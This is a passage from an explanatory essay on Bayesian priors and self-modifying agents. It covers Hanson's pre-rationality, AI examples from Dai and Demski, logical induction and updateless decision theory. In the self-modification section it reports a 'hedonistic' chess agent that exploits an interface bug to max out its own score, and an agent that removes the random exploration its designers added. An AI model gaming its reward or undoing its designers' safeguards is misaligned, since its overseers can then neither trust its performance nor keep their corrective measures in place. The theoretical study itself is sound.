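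The order of the remarks can affect the result. If the expert next says that B is at least as likely as A, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and A is again less likely than C. In the opposite order, the reasoner would end at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, with B less likely than A. In both cases the final probabilities satisfy the later remark and violate the earlier one, which Zhao calls recency bias. Hearing both remarks repeatedly reduces this bias, and in this example the probabilities approach one third each, which satisfies both remarks. The repeated remarks change the reasoner's beliefs without adding information, which for a Bayesian would be double counting, but here the repetition corrects an error that the rule itself introduced.

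Zhao's rule and Ortoleva's both let a reasoner respond to news that its prior was poorly suited to. Zhao's rule moves probability among existing hypotheses, while Ortoleva's can bring in a prior with different ones. Under Ortoleva's rule, a reasoner that gave zero probability to a coin being fair could come to consider that possibility by switching to a prior that included it. Under Zhao's rule, it would have to ignore even an expert who told it the coin was fair.

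## Learning where one's prior came from

A reasoner may also come to doubt its prior after learning where it came from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagines someone who is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that the conviction came from an experiment in which scientists altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the conviction seems irrational, even though the discovery provides no evidence about fleas. Hanson thinks ordinary inheritance raises the same problem. If a gene made people optimistic or pessimistic, and each child received a version at random, it might be irrational for a woman to be more optimistic than her sister only because they inherited different versions.

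### Pre-priors

Standard Bayesian models cannot express this thought, because in them every reasoner knows its own prior and everyone else's for certain, and so has no probabilities for what would be true if it had been given a different one. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which the reasoner does not yet know which prior each reasoner will get. Its probabilities at that stage are its pre-prior, and they cover every combination of how the world is and who gets which prior. The pre-prior represents what the reasoner now thinks about the process that gave people their priors, so nobody needs to have held it at an earlier time.

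Let q be a reasoner's pre-prior, p₁ the prior it receives, and p₂ to pₙ the priors that other people receive. Hanson's pre-rationality condition is that, for every event E,

q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = p₁(E)

The reasoner's prior must equal its pre-prior conditioned on the fact that nature assigned these particular priors. Hanson's theorems follow almost immediately from this condition. Other people's priors appear on the left side of the equation but not on the right, so they carry no further information about E once the reasoner's own prior is given. The condition also requires that the reasoner would have given E a higher probability only in circumstances where E really was more likely.

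Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose the first gives "finite" a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. The first astronomer's pre-prior must give "finite" 0.8 if nature assigned the priors as it did, and 0.3 if nature had swapped them. If she thinks the two assignments were equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that the actual one had a probability of 73 per cent in a finite universe and 22 per cent in an infinite one. She therefore has to believe that the assignment of priors at birth was correlated with the size of the universe. The second astronomer has to believe in the opposite correlation, so they also disagree about where their priors came from.

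Genes could not produce either correlation, because Mendel's rules apply equally to both astronomers and do not depend on cosmology. If both accept that their priors came from genes shuffled in this way, then "finite" is equally probable whether or not their priors were swapped, and the condition requires their priors to agree.

The argument requires only that each person's prior and pre-prior be consistent with each other, so people need not share a pre-prior. Nobody knows any genetics before having beliefs, so Hanson conditions both sides of the equation on background information such as Mendel's rules. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he sums up the belief that people with unusual priors are committed to as "my prior had special origins".

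### An AI whose prior came from a coin toss

Wei Dai, who wrote two commentaries on the paper, replaced the genes with a programmer who is building an AI. The AI will have a probability for just one event, that coin A lands heads when someone later tosses it. The programmer chooses that probability by tossing another coin, B. If B lands heads, the AI gets an "optimistic" prior of 0.6, and if B lands tails, a "pessimistic" prior of 0.4.

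The pre-rationality condition makes two demands:

q(A heads | AI gets 0.6) = 0.6

q(A heads | AI gets 0.4) = 0.4

If the tosses are independent, the outcome of B doesn't change the probabilities for A, so the two left-hand sides are equal. But the right-hand sides differ, so no pre-prior under which the tosses are independent can satisfy both equations. If B is fair, the only pre-prior that satisfies them gives the two coins a 60 per cent chance of landing the same way. If B is biased, the tosses are still positively correlated as long as both priors were possible.

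Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.6 that coin A lands heads, and the programmer assures it that the two coins are unrelated. It could restore consistency by believing they are connected anyway or by changing its 0.6, and Hanson's condition does not determine which. In discussion with Dai, Hanson suggested that a reasoner with a sensible pre-prior should change its prior to fit. That doesn't help this AI, which has to construct its pre-prior from its present beliefs. Under those beliefs, A lands heads with probability 0.6 however B landed, so conditioning on having received the optimistic prior gives 0.6 again. The AI concludes that it was lucky to receive that prior and that its pessimistic version would have been wrong. Had B landed tails, the pessimistic version would have concluded the same about the optimistic one.

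Still, there is a good argument that the programmer should have used 0.5. Whichever way A lands, a random choice between 0.6 and 0.4 has an average Brier penalty of 0.26, while a prior of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. The programmer should therefore prefer 0.5, whatever they think about coin A. But once the AI exists, it uses its own probabilities and expects a penalty of 0.24 if it stays at 0.6 and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. Like any coherent reasoner, it is immodest, so it would turn down the correction.

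Dai suggested that the AI might accept moving to 0.5 if it took its other version into account. The two are mirror images, so each can infer that the other would move if it did. By the optimistic AI's own probabilities, their average expected error would then be 0.25 instead of 0.26. But this gives the AI a reason to move only if it cares about the accuracy of a version of itself that never existed.

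Dai also doubted that the condition could apply to priors alone. If a reasoner should not let an accident of birth decide its beliefs, perhaps it should not let one decide its values either, in which case all its possible versions would have to want the same things. Dai took this as a sign that something was wrong with the condition. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they should not change when only the believer does, whereas values are about the person who has them.

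### Riana's kit and Sally's

A commenter on Dai's example described a case that seems to count against Hanson. A lottery gives away kits for building an AI, and each ticket has a three-digit number. The winner, Riana, builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the draw had gone differently, Sally would have won the kit. She is superstitious about her own tickets, and her AI would have given her next one a 1 in 10 chance.

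Riana's AI knows all this and thinks that Sally's AI would have been wrong. This view violates the condition, though it sounds reasonable, because the condition requires Sally's next ticket to have a 1 in 10 chance of winning in the circumstances where Sally got the kit. Hanson accepted that someone who reasonably believes a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational as the paper defines it. His main aim was to show that sane people who all consider one another sane should not have different priors.

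This concession means that failing the condition is not always a fault. Dai's AI and Riana's AI both fail it, and each says its other version would have been mistaken. But Riana's AI can support its opinion without relying on who built it. It can count the possible three-digit numbers, or look up how often Sally's past tickets won. Dai's AI can cite only its 0.6.

The remedy that suited the two coins would also work poorly here. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a prior of about 1 in 20, halfway between the two AIs' figures, would be better on average than picking one of their figures at random, but much worse than keeping Riana's.

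### A robot that repairs its own beliefs

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI researcher Abram Demski agrees with Hanson that there is something wrong with an AI that keeps its 0.6, even though it breaks no law of probability. Demski also agrees with Dai's complaint that Hanson gives the AI no way to improve. Hanson replied under the post that an algorithm for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask for, and that researchers can make progress by collecting constraints one at a time. Demski answered that Dai had asked about a particular AI that was already coherent. Demski compared pre-rationality to Nash equilibrium, which John Nash could define without explaining how players would reach it. But if nobody could ever explain how to become pre-rational, that would eventually count against the condition.

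Demski is less sure about pre-priors. No actual reasoner has one, so it is unclear why a reasoner should follow a rule about them. Demski would like a version of the condition that uses only the reasoner's own prior, and gives an example of what it might look like.

Cosmic rays occasionally strike a robot's memory and alter its probabilities, in effect writing a new prior into it. Its designers cannot shield it completely, but they can write its original probabilities so that it repairs itself when it finds evidence of a strike, provided that the damage is not too great. Suppose the robot finds 0.9 stored as its probability that a coin is type A. Its evidence makes it 99 per cent sure that a ray changed this number from 0.5. Its probability for type A should then be

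0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.504

The robot still weighs evidence by the same standard. It treats the number in memory like a reading from an instrument that sometimes fails, and conditions on evidence of a failure. If the ray had instead destroyed the robot's beliefs about rays, the robot would have had no reason to distrust the 0.9.

Dai's AI could have been built in the same way. Suppose it finds 0.6 in its memory and thinks it equally likely that an engineer put the number there after careful measurements of coin A or that a programmer chose it by tossing coin B. It would assign heads on coin A a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it initially assigns 0.55. When it learns that the programmer chose the number by tossing coin B, it conditions on that and moves to 0.5. It would also have ended at 0.5 if it had found 0.4 in memory, so it satisfies Hanson's condition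 once the background information includes the toss.

An AI without such probabilities can learn the same fact and stay at 0.6, because nothing in its prior implies that a number chosen by tossing coin B is a poor guide to coin A. It can move to 0.5 only by replacing its standard, and its current standard gives it no reason to do that. A designer can avoid this by including doubts about the prior in the prior from the beginning.

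### Beliefs with arbitrary causes

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose to study philosophy at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He came to accept the distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept it and Harvard students to reject it, though they all knew the same arguments. Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008) gives an example closer to Dai's. Fred's parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood, and he realises that his politics would have been quite different if the coin had landed the other way.

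Joshua Schechter, replying to Elga, reports that Elga rejects the simple answer that Fred should become less confident because his opinions reflect something besides the evidence. Roger White is also sceptical. He thinks any force in Cohen's worry comes from the fact that intelligent people disagree with Cohen. He also warns that if we needed independent grounds for trusting our reasoning before relying on it, we would end up trusting nothing.

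Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks the requirement White considers is too strong. She proposes that people need to revise a belief only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means setting aside the belief itself and their arguments for it. In her example, everyone in an experiment sees the same data on whether pets help elderly patients, but half of the participants first watch a video with hidden cues that make them read the data as favourable. A participant who found the data convincing then learns about the cues, but not which group she was in. She cannot reply that she must have been lucky because pets do help. The experimenter can keep the same belief, because nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with the experimenter's judgment.

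By this test, Dai's AI should give up its 0.6 if it has other beliefs by which to judge that figure. If it knows that ordinary coins land heads about half the time, it can set aside its opinion of coin A, note that an unrelated toss produced that opinion, and settle on 0.5. Riana's AI can keep its figure. But Vavova's test does not require a reasoner to revise a belief on which all its other beliefs rest. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all depend on the distinction he learned at Oxford. If he set that distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to judge whether he was mistaken.

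*Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a LessWrong wiki entry, describes an AI close to that position. A drunk programmer set its "optimism", on a scale from −100 to +100, by mashing the number pad, and the setting affects its beliefs about everything it does not yet know. The AI can still predict the world well where it has plenty of data, and from those beliefs it can work out that the setting was random. It might also compare its early guesses with what happened, and use any consistent error to correct its guesses about matters it cannot check.

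Schoenfield thinks that learning a belief has an arbitrary cause should worry people only if it suggests that they reasoned irrationally. Suppose the evidence permits both belief and disbelief in God, and someone believes only because of the community they grew up in. Had they grown up elsewhere, they would have reached a different but equally rational view. Schoenfield thinks they can still keep their belief. Leaving their reasoning aside, they might well be wrong, but that is equally true of a perfect reasoner who thought about the question alone in a cave. If that were enough reason to give up a belief, people would have to give up every belief on which rational people can differ.

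If priors of 0.6 and 0.4 were both reasonable for coin A, then on Schoenfield's view the AI could keep whichever it got. That seems wrong for an ordinary coin, but only because most of us have seen enough coins to think 0.5 is the reasonable prior. Her view is more plausible for the astronomers, if the evidence doesn't settle the size of the universe.

Schoenfield's view also gives a reason to reject Hanson's condition. The condition closely resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, but the reasoner has no prior yet and defers to the one it is about to receive, rather than to its own later opinions. Schoenfield thinks people should defer to their future selves only if those selves will weigh evidence as they do now. Someone who is undecided about Cohen's distinction, and learns that studying at Oxford will persuade them of it, should not accept it as soon as they are admitted. For the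 same reason, a reasoner's pre-prior need not match every prior it might receive.

### Every justification starts somewhere

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect the sun to rise tomorrow. It has always risen before, but that is a reason only if the future resembles the past. Appealing to the principle that simpler theories are more likely to be true raises the same problem, because the evidence for that principle is also its past success. As Demski explains Yudkowsky's position, no chain of justification goes back forever through unbiased steps, so finding some bias in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason to abandon the prior.

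The two-coin case supports part of this. The AI distrusts its 0.6 because it believes coins A and B have nothing to do with each other, but that belief also comes from its prior. An AI built to expect separately tossed coins to match 60 per cent of the time would meet Hanson's condition and find nothing to correct. So the condition cannot replace a sensible starting point, and a reasoner that tried to set aside every belief with an arbitrary cause would have no way to assess causes.

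But it does not follow that the AI should keep the 0.6, because it can rely on its general beliefs about coins while doubting one number that conflicts with them. Yudkowsky's argument defends a prior as a whole against the demand for outside justification, but it is a much weaker defense of one part that the rest of the prior gives reason to doubt.

It can be hard to say what should replace the suspect prior. In a comment on Demski's post, one reader imagined that a die roll had set each person's prior for each of many claims, at anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, and doubted that adopting the average of 0.35 would help. Another correctly replied that it would reduce the expected squared error. The reduction is about 0.03 whichever claims are true, but 0.35 has no more connection to whether a claim is true than the die rolls had.

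Priors can also be averaged in more than one way. Suppose a programmer tossed a coin to decide whether an AI's prior for type A would be 0.9 or 0.3. The AI received 0.9 and has since seen one head, which is three times as probable under type A as under type B. If it returns to the ordinary average of the two priors, 0.6, and then conditions on the head, it reaches 0.82. If it averages the log odds instead, it starts from 0.66 and reaches 0.85. Neither calculation counts the head twice, because the programmer's toss, like the supplier's label, did not depend on that head.

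Sometimes a prior does already take the data into account. Suppose the AI has a prior of 0.75 for type A and is about to update to 0.9 after seeing one head. It then learns that its programmer had started at 0.5, watched that same toss, and raised the figure to 0.75 because of it. The prior already reflects the head, so the AI should stay at 0.75. In this case, the AI would have counted the head twice if it had accepted its prior without asking where it came from.

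## Machines that can rewrite their own priors

A program that can edit its own code can overwrite its prior as easily as any other number in its memory. The prior it writes depends on how it evaluates the edit beforehand.

### The stability argument

In the earlier example, the coin reasoner bets $100 at even odds on the coin's type after seeing one toss. With its prior of 0.5 for type A, it expects to make $50 on average. If it changed that prior to 0.9 before the toss, it would bet on A whatever the result and, by its current probabilities, expect to make nothing on average. If it changed the prior to 0.6, it would still bet on A after heads and on B after tails, as it does now. Any prior between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to these same bets, and no prior leads to better ones.

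The general argument has four premises. The agent foresees how an edit would change its later decisions. It judges those decisions by its current prior and goals, not the ones the edit would install. It then chooses the best option by that standard, without error. Finally, the edit affects the world only through the agent's later decisions, so nobody rewards or punishes the agent for its beliefs themselves. (God's offer in Ye's example breaks this last premise.) Given all four, the agent is comparing ways of responding to future evidence. By its current prior, the best way is to condition that prior on the evidence and act on the result, which it will do anyway if it doesn't edit itself. It therefore expects decisions made with any other prior to do no better.

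Stephen Omohundro argued similarly about goals in 2008, saying that an agent is more likely to achieve what it wants now if its future self still wants it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a version for agents that edit themselves only when they expect a strict gain. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction. In its model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy that the agent will follow from the next step on. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any history.

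Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have by then, so its best move is to give itself a goal that every outcome satisfies. Their example is a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to set its own score permanently to the maximum. An "ignorant" agent overlooks how edits will affect its later choices, so it is indifferent between editing and not editing, and may harm itself by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees these effects and judges them by its current goals. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original standard. At each step, if the next policy would act worse after some observation that might occur, choosing it would have a lower expected value now, so an optimal agent would not choose it.

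The theorem covers only the histories that the agent reaches. It also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on its edits. Because the theorem holds the agent's beliefs fixed, a rewritten prior can enter the model only as a changed policy. If we treat the rewrite as a changed policy, the theorem allows the coin reasoner to write in 0.6 but not 0.9.

The theorem doesn't imply that the prior is good. Everitt and colleagues point out that Bayesian agents may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. A designer can add occasional random actions to prevent this, but an agent that expects those actions to leave it worse off may remove them.

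### Agents that make mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax the premises one at a time. Suppose an agent can gain at most 1 per step and discounts the future by 10 per cent a step, so the most it can hope for is 10. If it sometimes accepts options that fall short of the best by 0.01, the possible damage grows. Harm that arrives much later counts for little today, so a small tolerance now lets through an edit that will be very costly when its effects arrive. At step *t*, the worst-case loss is

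0.01 / 0.9^(t − 1)

which is about 1.75 at step 50. By step 67 the agent could lose everything.

By contrast, if an agent chooses perfectly but has an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, its worst-case loss is about 1.65 and does not grow with time. (Both figures are correct up to a constant factor.) The agent makes only those edits that look good by its own beliefs, so the power to edit itself neither worsens its errors nor gives it a way to correct them.

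Real systems usually choose edits by testing them, which brings back the problem of using the same data twice. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats choosing edits as another layer of learning, which can itself overfit, or fit accidents of the data. Some learners are guaranteed to do about as well on new cases as on old ones, whatever process produces the cases. The paper proves that such guarantees survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of the whole set of hypotheses the agent could ever reach by editing itself.

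*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a practical example of this problem. An agent wrote edits to its own weights overnight, tried them on small tests of its own, and then faced a check on 256 tasks it had not used to choose edits. On one night its own tests showed more completed tasks, but the reserved tasks did not confirm the improvement. Without the check, the agent would have adopted the edit. The check is a form of data splitting, which statisticians use for the same problem.

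Passing one such check is weak evidence about the edits that follow. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two agents with the same language model, tests and successful first edit. One can improve further, but the other never again produces an edit that makes any difference.

### Trusting a distribution one has not computed

The stability argument also assumes that the agent already knows what its prior implies, which a machine with limited computing power often doesn't. Suppose the coin reasoner has to give a probability that the 87,653rd digit of π is even. It has not worked out the digit, so it says 0.5, expecting a Brier penalty of 0.25 and a higher penalty for any other number it could name. But it could decide to adopt whatever probability follows from the output of a reliable program for computing π. That probability will be either 0 or 1, and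 the reasoner expects a penalty of about zero even though it can't say which.

This is consistent with the result that coherent reasoners expect their own probabilities to score best, because that result covers only rival probabilities that the reasoner can specify. Here the reasoner has only a description of the rival probabilities and good grounds for trusting them, as a patient may trust a doctor's opinion before hearing it.

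A coherent reasoner could not have been at 0.5 before it saw the program's output, which is a problem for the view that it simply conditions on that output. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner that has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. Such a reasoner must be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies the claim, and the axioms of arithmetic imply every digit of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of a true claim about a distant digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

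A *simple* Bayesian reasons by conditioning. A *reflective* Bayesian also believes that conditioning is always the right way to reason, and that belief needs extra support. The digit of π is a counterexample to two assumptions that might support it: that no available distribution contains more information than one's own, and that only observation can supply information. A third possible assumption, that some hypothesis in the prior is true or at least better than the rest, fails for the reasoner that considered only biases of 2/3 and 1/3 for a fair coin. It had no best hypothesis, and did worse by conditioning than by ignoring the tosses. A simple Bayesian that doubts these assumptions can consistently approve of changing its beliefs in a way other than conditioning.

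This does not justify counting the same head twice, because the second count gives the reasoner no new information, whereas running the program does.

### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey went further and held that a rational change of belief need not come from conditioning at all. He called this view radical probabilism. It began with uncertain evidence. Suppose the coin reasoner glimpses the toss in poor light and becomes 80 per cent sure that it landed heads. It can't condition on heads, because it isn't certain of heads. Jeffrey's formula averages the two answers that conditioning would give:

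0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

This leaves the probabilities of type A given heads and given tails unchanged. Jeffrey did not regard even this formula as compulsory. A person may think about an argument for a week and change their mind without being able to name any observation that caused the change.

The Dutch book argument for conditioning covers only changes that a bookmaker can predict, but a weaker requirement survives. The reasoner's present probability for any claim must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later:

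P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)]

Suppose the coin reasoner's probability that the coin is type A is 0.5 today, but it expects tomorrow's probability, *c*, to be 0.6 on average. A bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket for $60 that will pay $100 × *c* tomorrow. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from the reasoner for $50 that pays $100 if the coin is type A. Tomorrow, the bookmaker pays out $100 × *c* on the first ticket and sells the second back for $100 × *c*. These amounts cancel whatever *c* is, so the bookmaker keeps the $10 difference between the original ticket prices.

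The requirement rules out any plan to shift a probability in a known direction. A machine that expects its next edit to make it more confident of type A should either be more confident already or reject the edit. The requirement also rules out the reasoner that accepts its posterior after a head but revises its prior after a tail. The double counter is harder to detect because its planned probabilities for type A average out correctly. It fails only on claims that also involve the toss, as in Huttegger's test, but the equation has to hold for every claim.

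Critics object that this still leaves too much open. Suppose a reasoner plans to move its probability for type A to 0.6 if an unrelated coin lands heads and to 0.4 if it lands tails. Its expected probability for type A is still 0.5, so the plan violates the equation only for the combined claim that the first coin is type A and the other lands heads, where the reasoner has 0.25 now and expects 0.3. If the move were caused by something the reasoner could not express, it could not form such a claim, and the move would satisfy the equation. A radical probabilist would refuse a pill that scrambled its beliefs, but the equation does not require the refusal. That depends on a prior opinion about which processes deserve trust, which the theory takes as given. A double counter that had not planned its jump to 0.9 could describe it as a change of mind without violating the equation.

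The view can look especially unhelpful to an engineer, who has to write some rule into the machine. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that one fixed program can carry out any number of self-revisions, as long as a definite procedure governs them. So a machine's revisions are in principle predictable, and the old argument for conditioning seems to apply again. A fixed program doesn't imply a fixed prior, though, since the double counter could also run on one. The best reply to the argument for conditioning is that the machine often can't predict its own revisions without doing the reasoning that produces them.

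### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues developed that reply into a theory. They imagine a market in which every sentence of mathematics has a price between zero and one dollar. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. Prices may change each day, while a slow theorem prover publishes more proven sentences.

Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices. A trader's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Both conditions take into account every value the holdings could have, given the proofs published so far. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader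 has risked about $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If someone has proved that at least one of two sentences is true, and shares in them sell for 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader of this kind exploit the market. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare it to a weaker ban on Dutch books that considers only bookmakers with limited computing power. A trader could profit from any pattern that a fast program can detect, so the prices must come to reflect it. If no quick method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a simple rule generates an endless series of theorems, their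 prices approach a dollar, often long before the prover reaches them.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build such a market. They require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one would do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm gives the traders budgets and combines the traders into one, including more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, and so at most $1 in total.

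Continuity also deals with sentences about the market itself. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and the price too low; if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and the price too high. As *n* grows, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on.

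The market's probabilities can change through computation alone. When a trader finds a pattern, its orders move the prices without any new observation of the world. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, today's price matches today's expected value of the price at any chosen later date. This is the radical probabilist's equation, which is a theorem here rather than a requirement. They also prove a form of self-trust. Conditional on the market later giving a sentence a probability above 0.95, its current probability for that sentence is already at least about 0.95. The theorem makes an exception for self-referential sentences like the one above, where the market's later probability can be predictably wrong.

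Still, the theory is of limited help with ordinary priors. The list of traders and their budgets works much like a prior, and the algorithm never revises it. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, it can't focus computation on a question that matters, and no one can compute how long it will take to reach good prices. Because the criterion concerns only unlimited profits, a market could set bad prices for a million days and still satisfy it. A machine therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether a particular change to its prior was a good one.

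### Letting the original prior decide

Under updateless decision theory, an agent always uses its original prior to make decisions. It learns facts like any other agent, but it follows the overall policy that had the highest expected value under that prior, rather than choosing actions by their expected value given what it has learned.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, illustrate the appeal with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but foresees exactly how she will respond. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares and the predictor swerves.

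If Alice decides after seeing the predictor's move, she will swerve whenever it dares, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she loses 1. If her policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, it foresees that and swerves.

Now suppose some predictors are crazy and dare whatever happens. If Alice gives this a prior probability of *p*, her two policies have these expected values:

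always dare: −10*p*

swerve if the predictor dares: −1

With *p* = 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5 and is the better policy. When Alice meets a crazy predictor, she sees it dare and knows for certain that it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. If she is updateless, she drives on and crashes, though swerving would have lost her only 1. Daring is the wrong choice under her posterior, but she does it because always daring halves her average loss under her prior.

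This is also a case where a realistic agent would want to rewrite itself. If Alice normally acts on her posterior, she would gain 0.5 on average by editing herself before the game to act on her prior. The edit changes which probabilities guide her choices but leaves the prior unchanged. She gains because the predictor responds directly to her policy, which the stability argument's last premise rules out.

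The drawback is that the agent "in some senses, does not learn", according to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*. In a standard example called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails the predictor asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays, since the policy is worth $4,950 on average. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a version in which the mugging repeats but every round depends on the same toss. If every round had these stakes, the agent would keep paying long after it learned that the coin had landed tails.

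### When the original prior left something out

An agent that binds itself to its first prior has a problem if that prior was incomplete. Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor could be crazy. She expects every predictor to swerve, so she plans to always dare. Then she sees a predictor dare, and it occurs to her that a predictor might be crazy.

Macé and colleagues distinguish two responses. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent uses its present understanding to decide what prior it *should* have had at the start. It then adopts the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, then under that prior always daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

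She should not treat having just seen a predictor dare as a reason to raise that 1/2. The revised prior has to describe her position before anyone moved. The food inspector had to meet the same requirement to avoid counting her five positive tests twice. Macé and colleagues say little about how to find such a prior.

An open-minded agent can be manipulated. A normal predictor that knows how Alice will react can dare on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then loses 1 to an opponent who would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent whose awareness can grow is both safe from this kind of manipulation and certain to follow the policy its improved prior recommends. They consider an agent that ignores a new idea whenever acting on it would let an opponent exploit the agent. In this example that agent dares,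 with an expected loss of 5 by its own revised prior. They prefer the agent that sometimes lets itself be exploited, which seems right here, since losing 1 to a bluff is better than an even chance of losing 10. They leave open when an open-minded agent would choose to edit itself into a closed-minded one. It might do so if opponents found the simpler policy easier to predict, and therefore more convincing as a threat.

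*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes another approach, in which agents keep a set of distributions instead of a single prior. They rate each policy by its lowest expected value across the set and choose the policy with the highest rating. The ratings can depend on the policy itself, so the method can handle predictors. If Alice's set allowed any probability of craziness from 0.05 to 0.5, she would rate always daring at −5 and swerving at −1, so she would swerve. That protects her against having picked the wrong number within the range, but every normal predictor will then dare. The set also protects her against crazy predictors only if it includes the possibility that they exist.

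### Storing the evidence

All these ways of correcting a prior depend on what the machine has kept. It can store its evidence and work out its beliefs when it needs them, or store only its latest posterior. If the prior was right, both designs give the same beliefs, but the second needs far less memory.

Suppose a machine considers only coin types A and B, with equal priors, and sees twenty tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails. Its posterior is still 0.5 for each type. It then realises that its prior was too narrow, and decides that it should have given 10 per cent to a fair coin and 45 per cent each to types A and B, plus one in a million to a coin that always alternates, starting with either heads or tails.

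| What the machine kept | What it can now conclude |
|---|---|
| Posterior only | Nothing beyond its new prior |
| Totals: ten heads, ten tails | The coin is fair, with a probability of about 66 per cent, if alternation is left aside |
| The full sequence | The coin alternates, with a probability of about 78 per cent |

The totals contain all the evidence about hypotheses with a fixed chance of heads, so they are a good summary until someone thinks of a different kind of hypothesis. The 78 per cent figure also depends on the one in a million, which the machine must be able to justify without using the tosses.

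A machine that stores its old prior and its posterior, but not its data, can still exchange that prior for another by the formula given earlier, provided the new prior contains no new hypotheses. But it can't detect double counting, because a stored probability of 0.9 for type A could come from two heads or from one head counted twice. If there was only one head, a machine with a record of its tosses can recompute the probability and get 0.75. If it also logs what prompted each change to its prior, it can check whether the data it is about to condition on had already shaped that prior.

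The original prior is also worth storing. An updateless agent needs it for every decision, and a machine that has overwritten it can recover it only by dividing the likelihood out of the posterior, which fails for any hypothesis whose probability the evidence has reduced to zero. Full records take up memory and recomputing from them takes time, so a designer may prefer to keep recent evidence in full and reduce older evidence to totals. Years later, the machine could still add the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but it could no longer find out that the early tosses had alternated.

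## Choosing the inductive bias of a learning system

Most learning systems in use have no explicit prior to store, log or overwrite. But what they learn from examples still depends on their designers' choices, which are often made after seeing how earlier versions performed on similar data. These choices serve much the same function as a prior, and designers can count the same evidence twice when making them.

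### Architecture, training and pretraining as a prior

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples but give different outputs on new ones, so something besides the data has to determine which setting training produces.

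Part of the selection comes from the architecture, which is the form of the formula. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, so what it learns about cats in one corner carries over to the others. The training method also matters. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, starts from random weights and reaches some solutions much more readily than others. For a language model, the largest influence may be pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text before anyone gives it a particular task.

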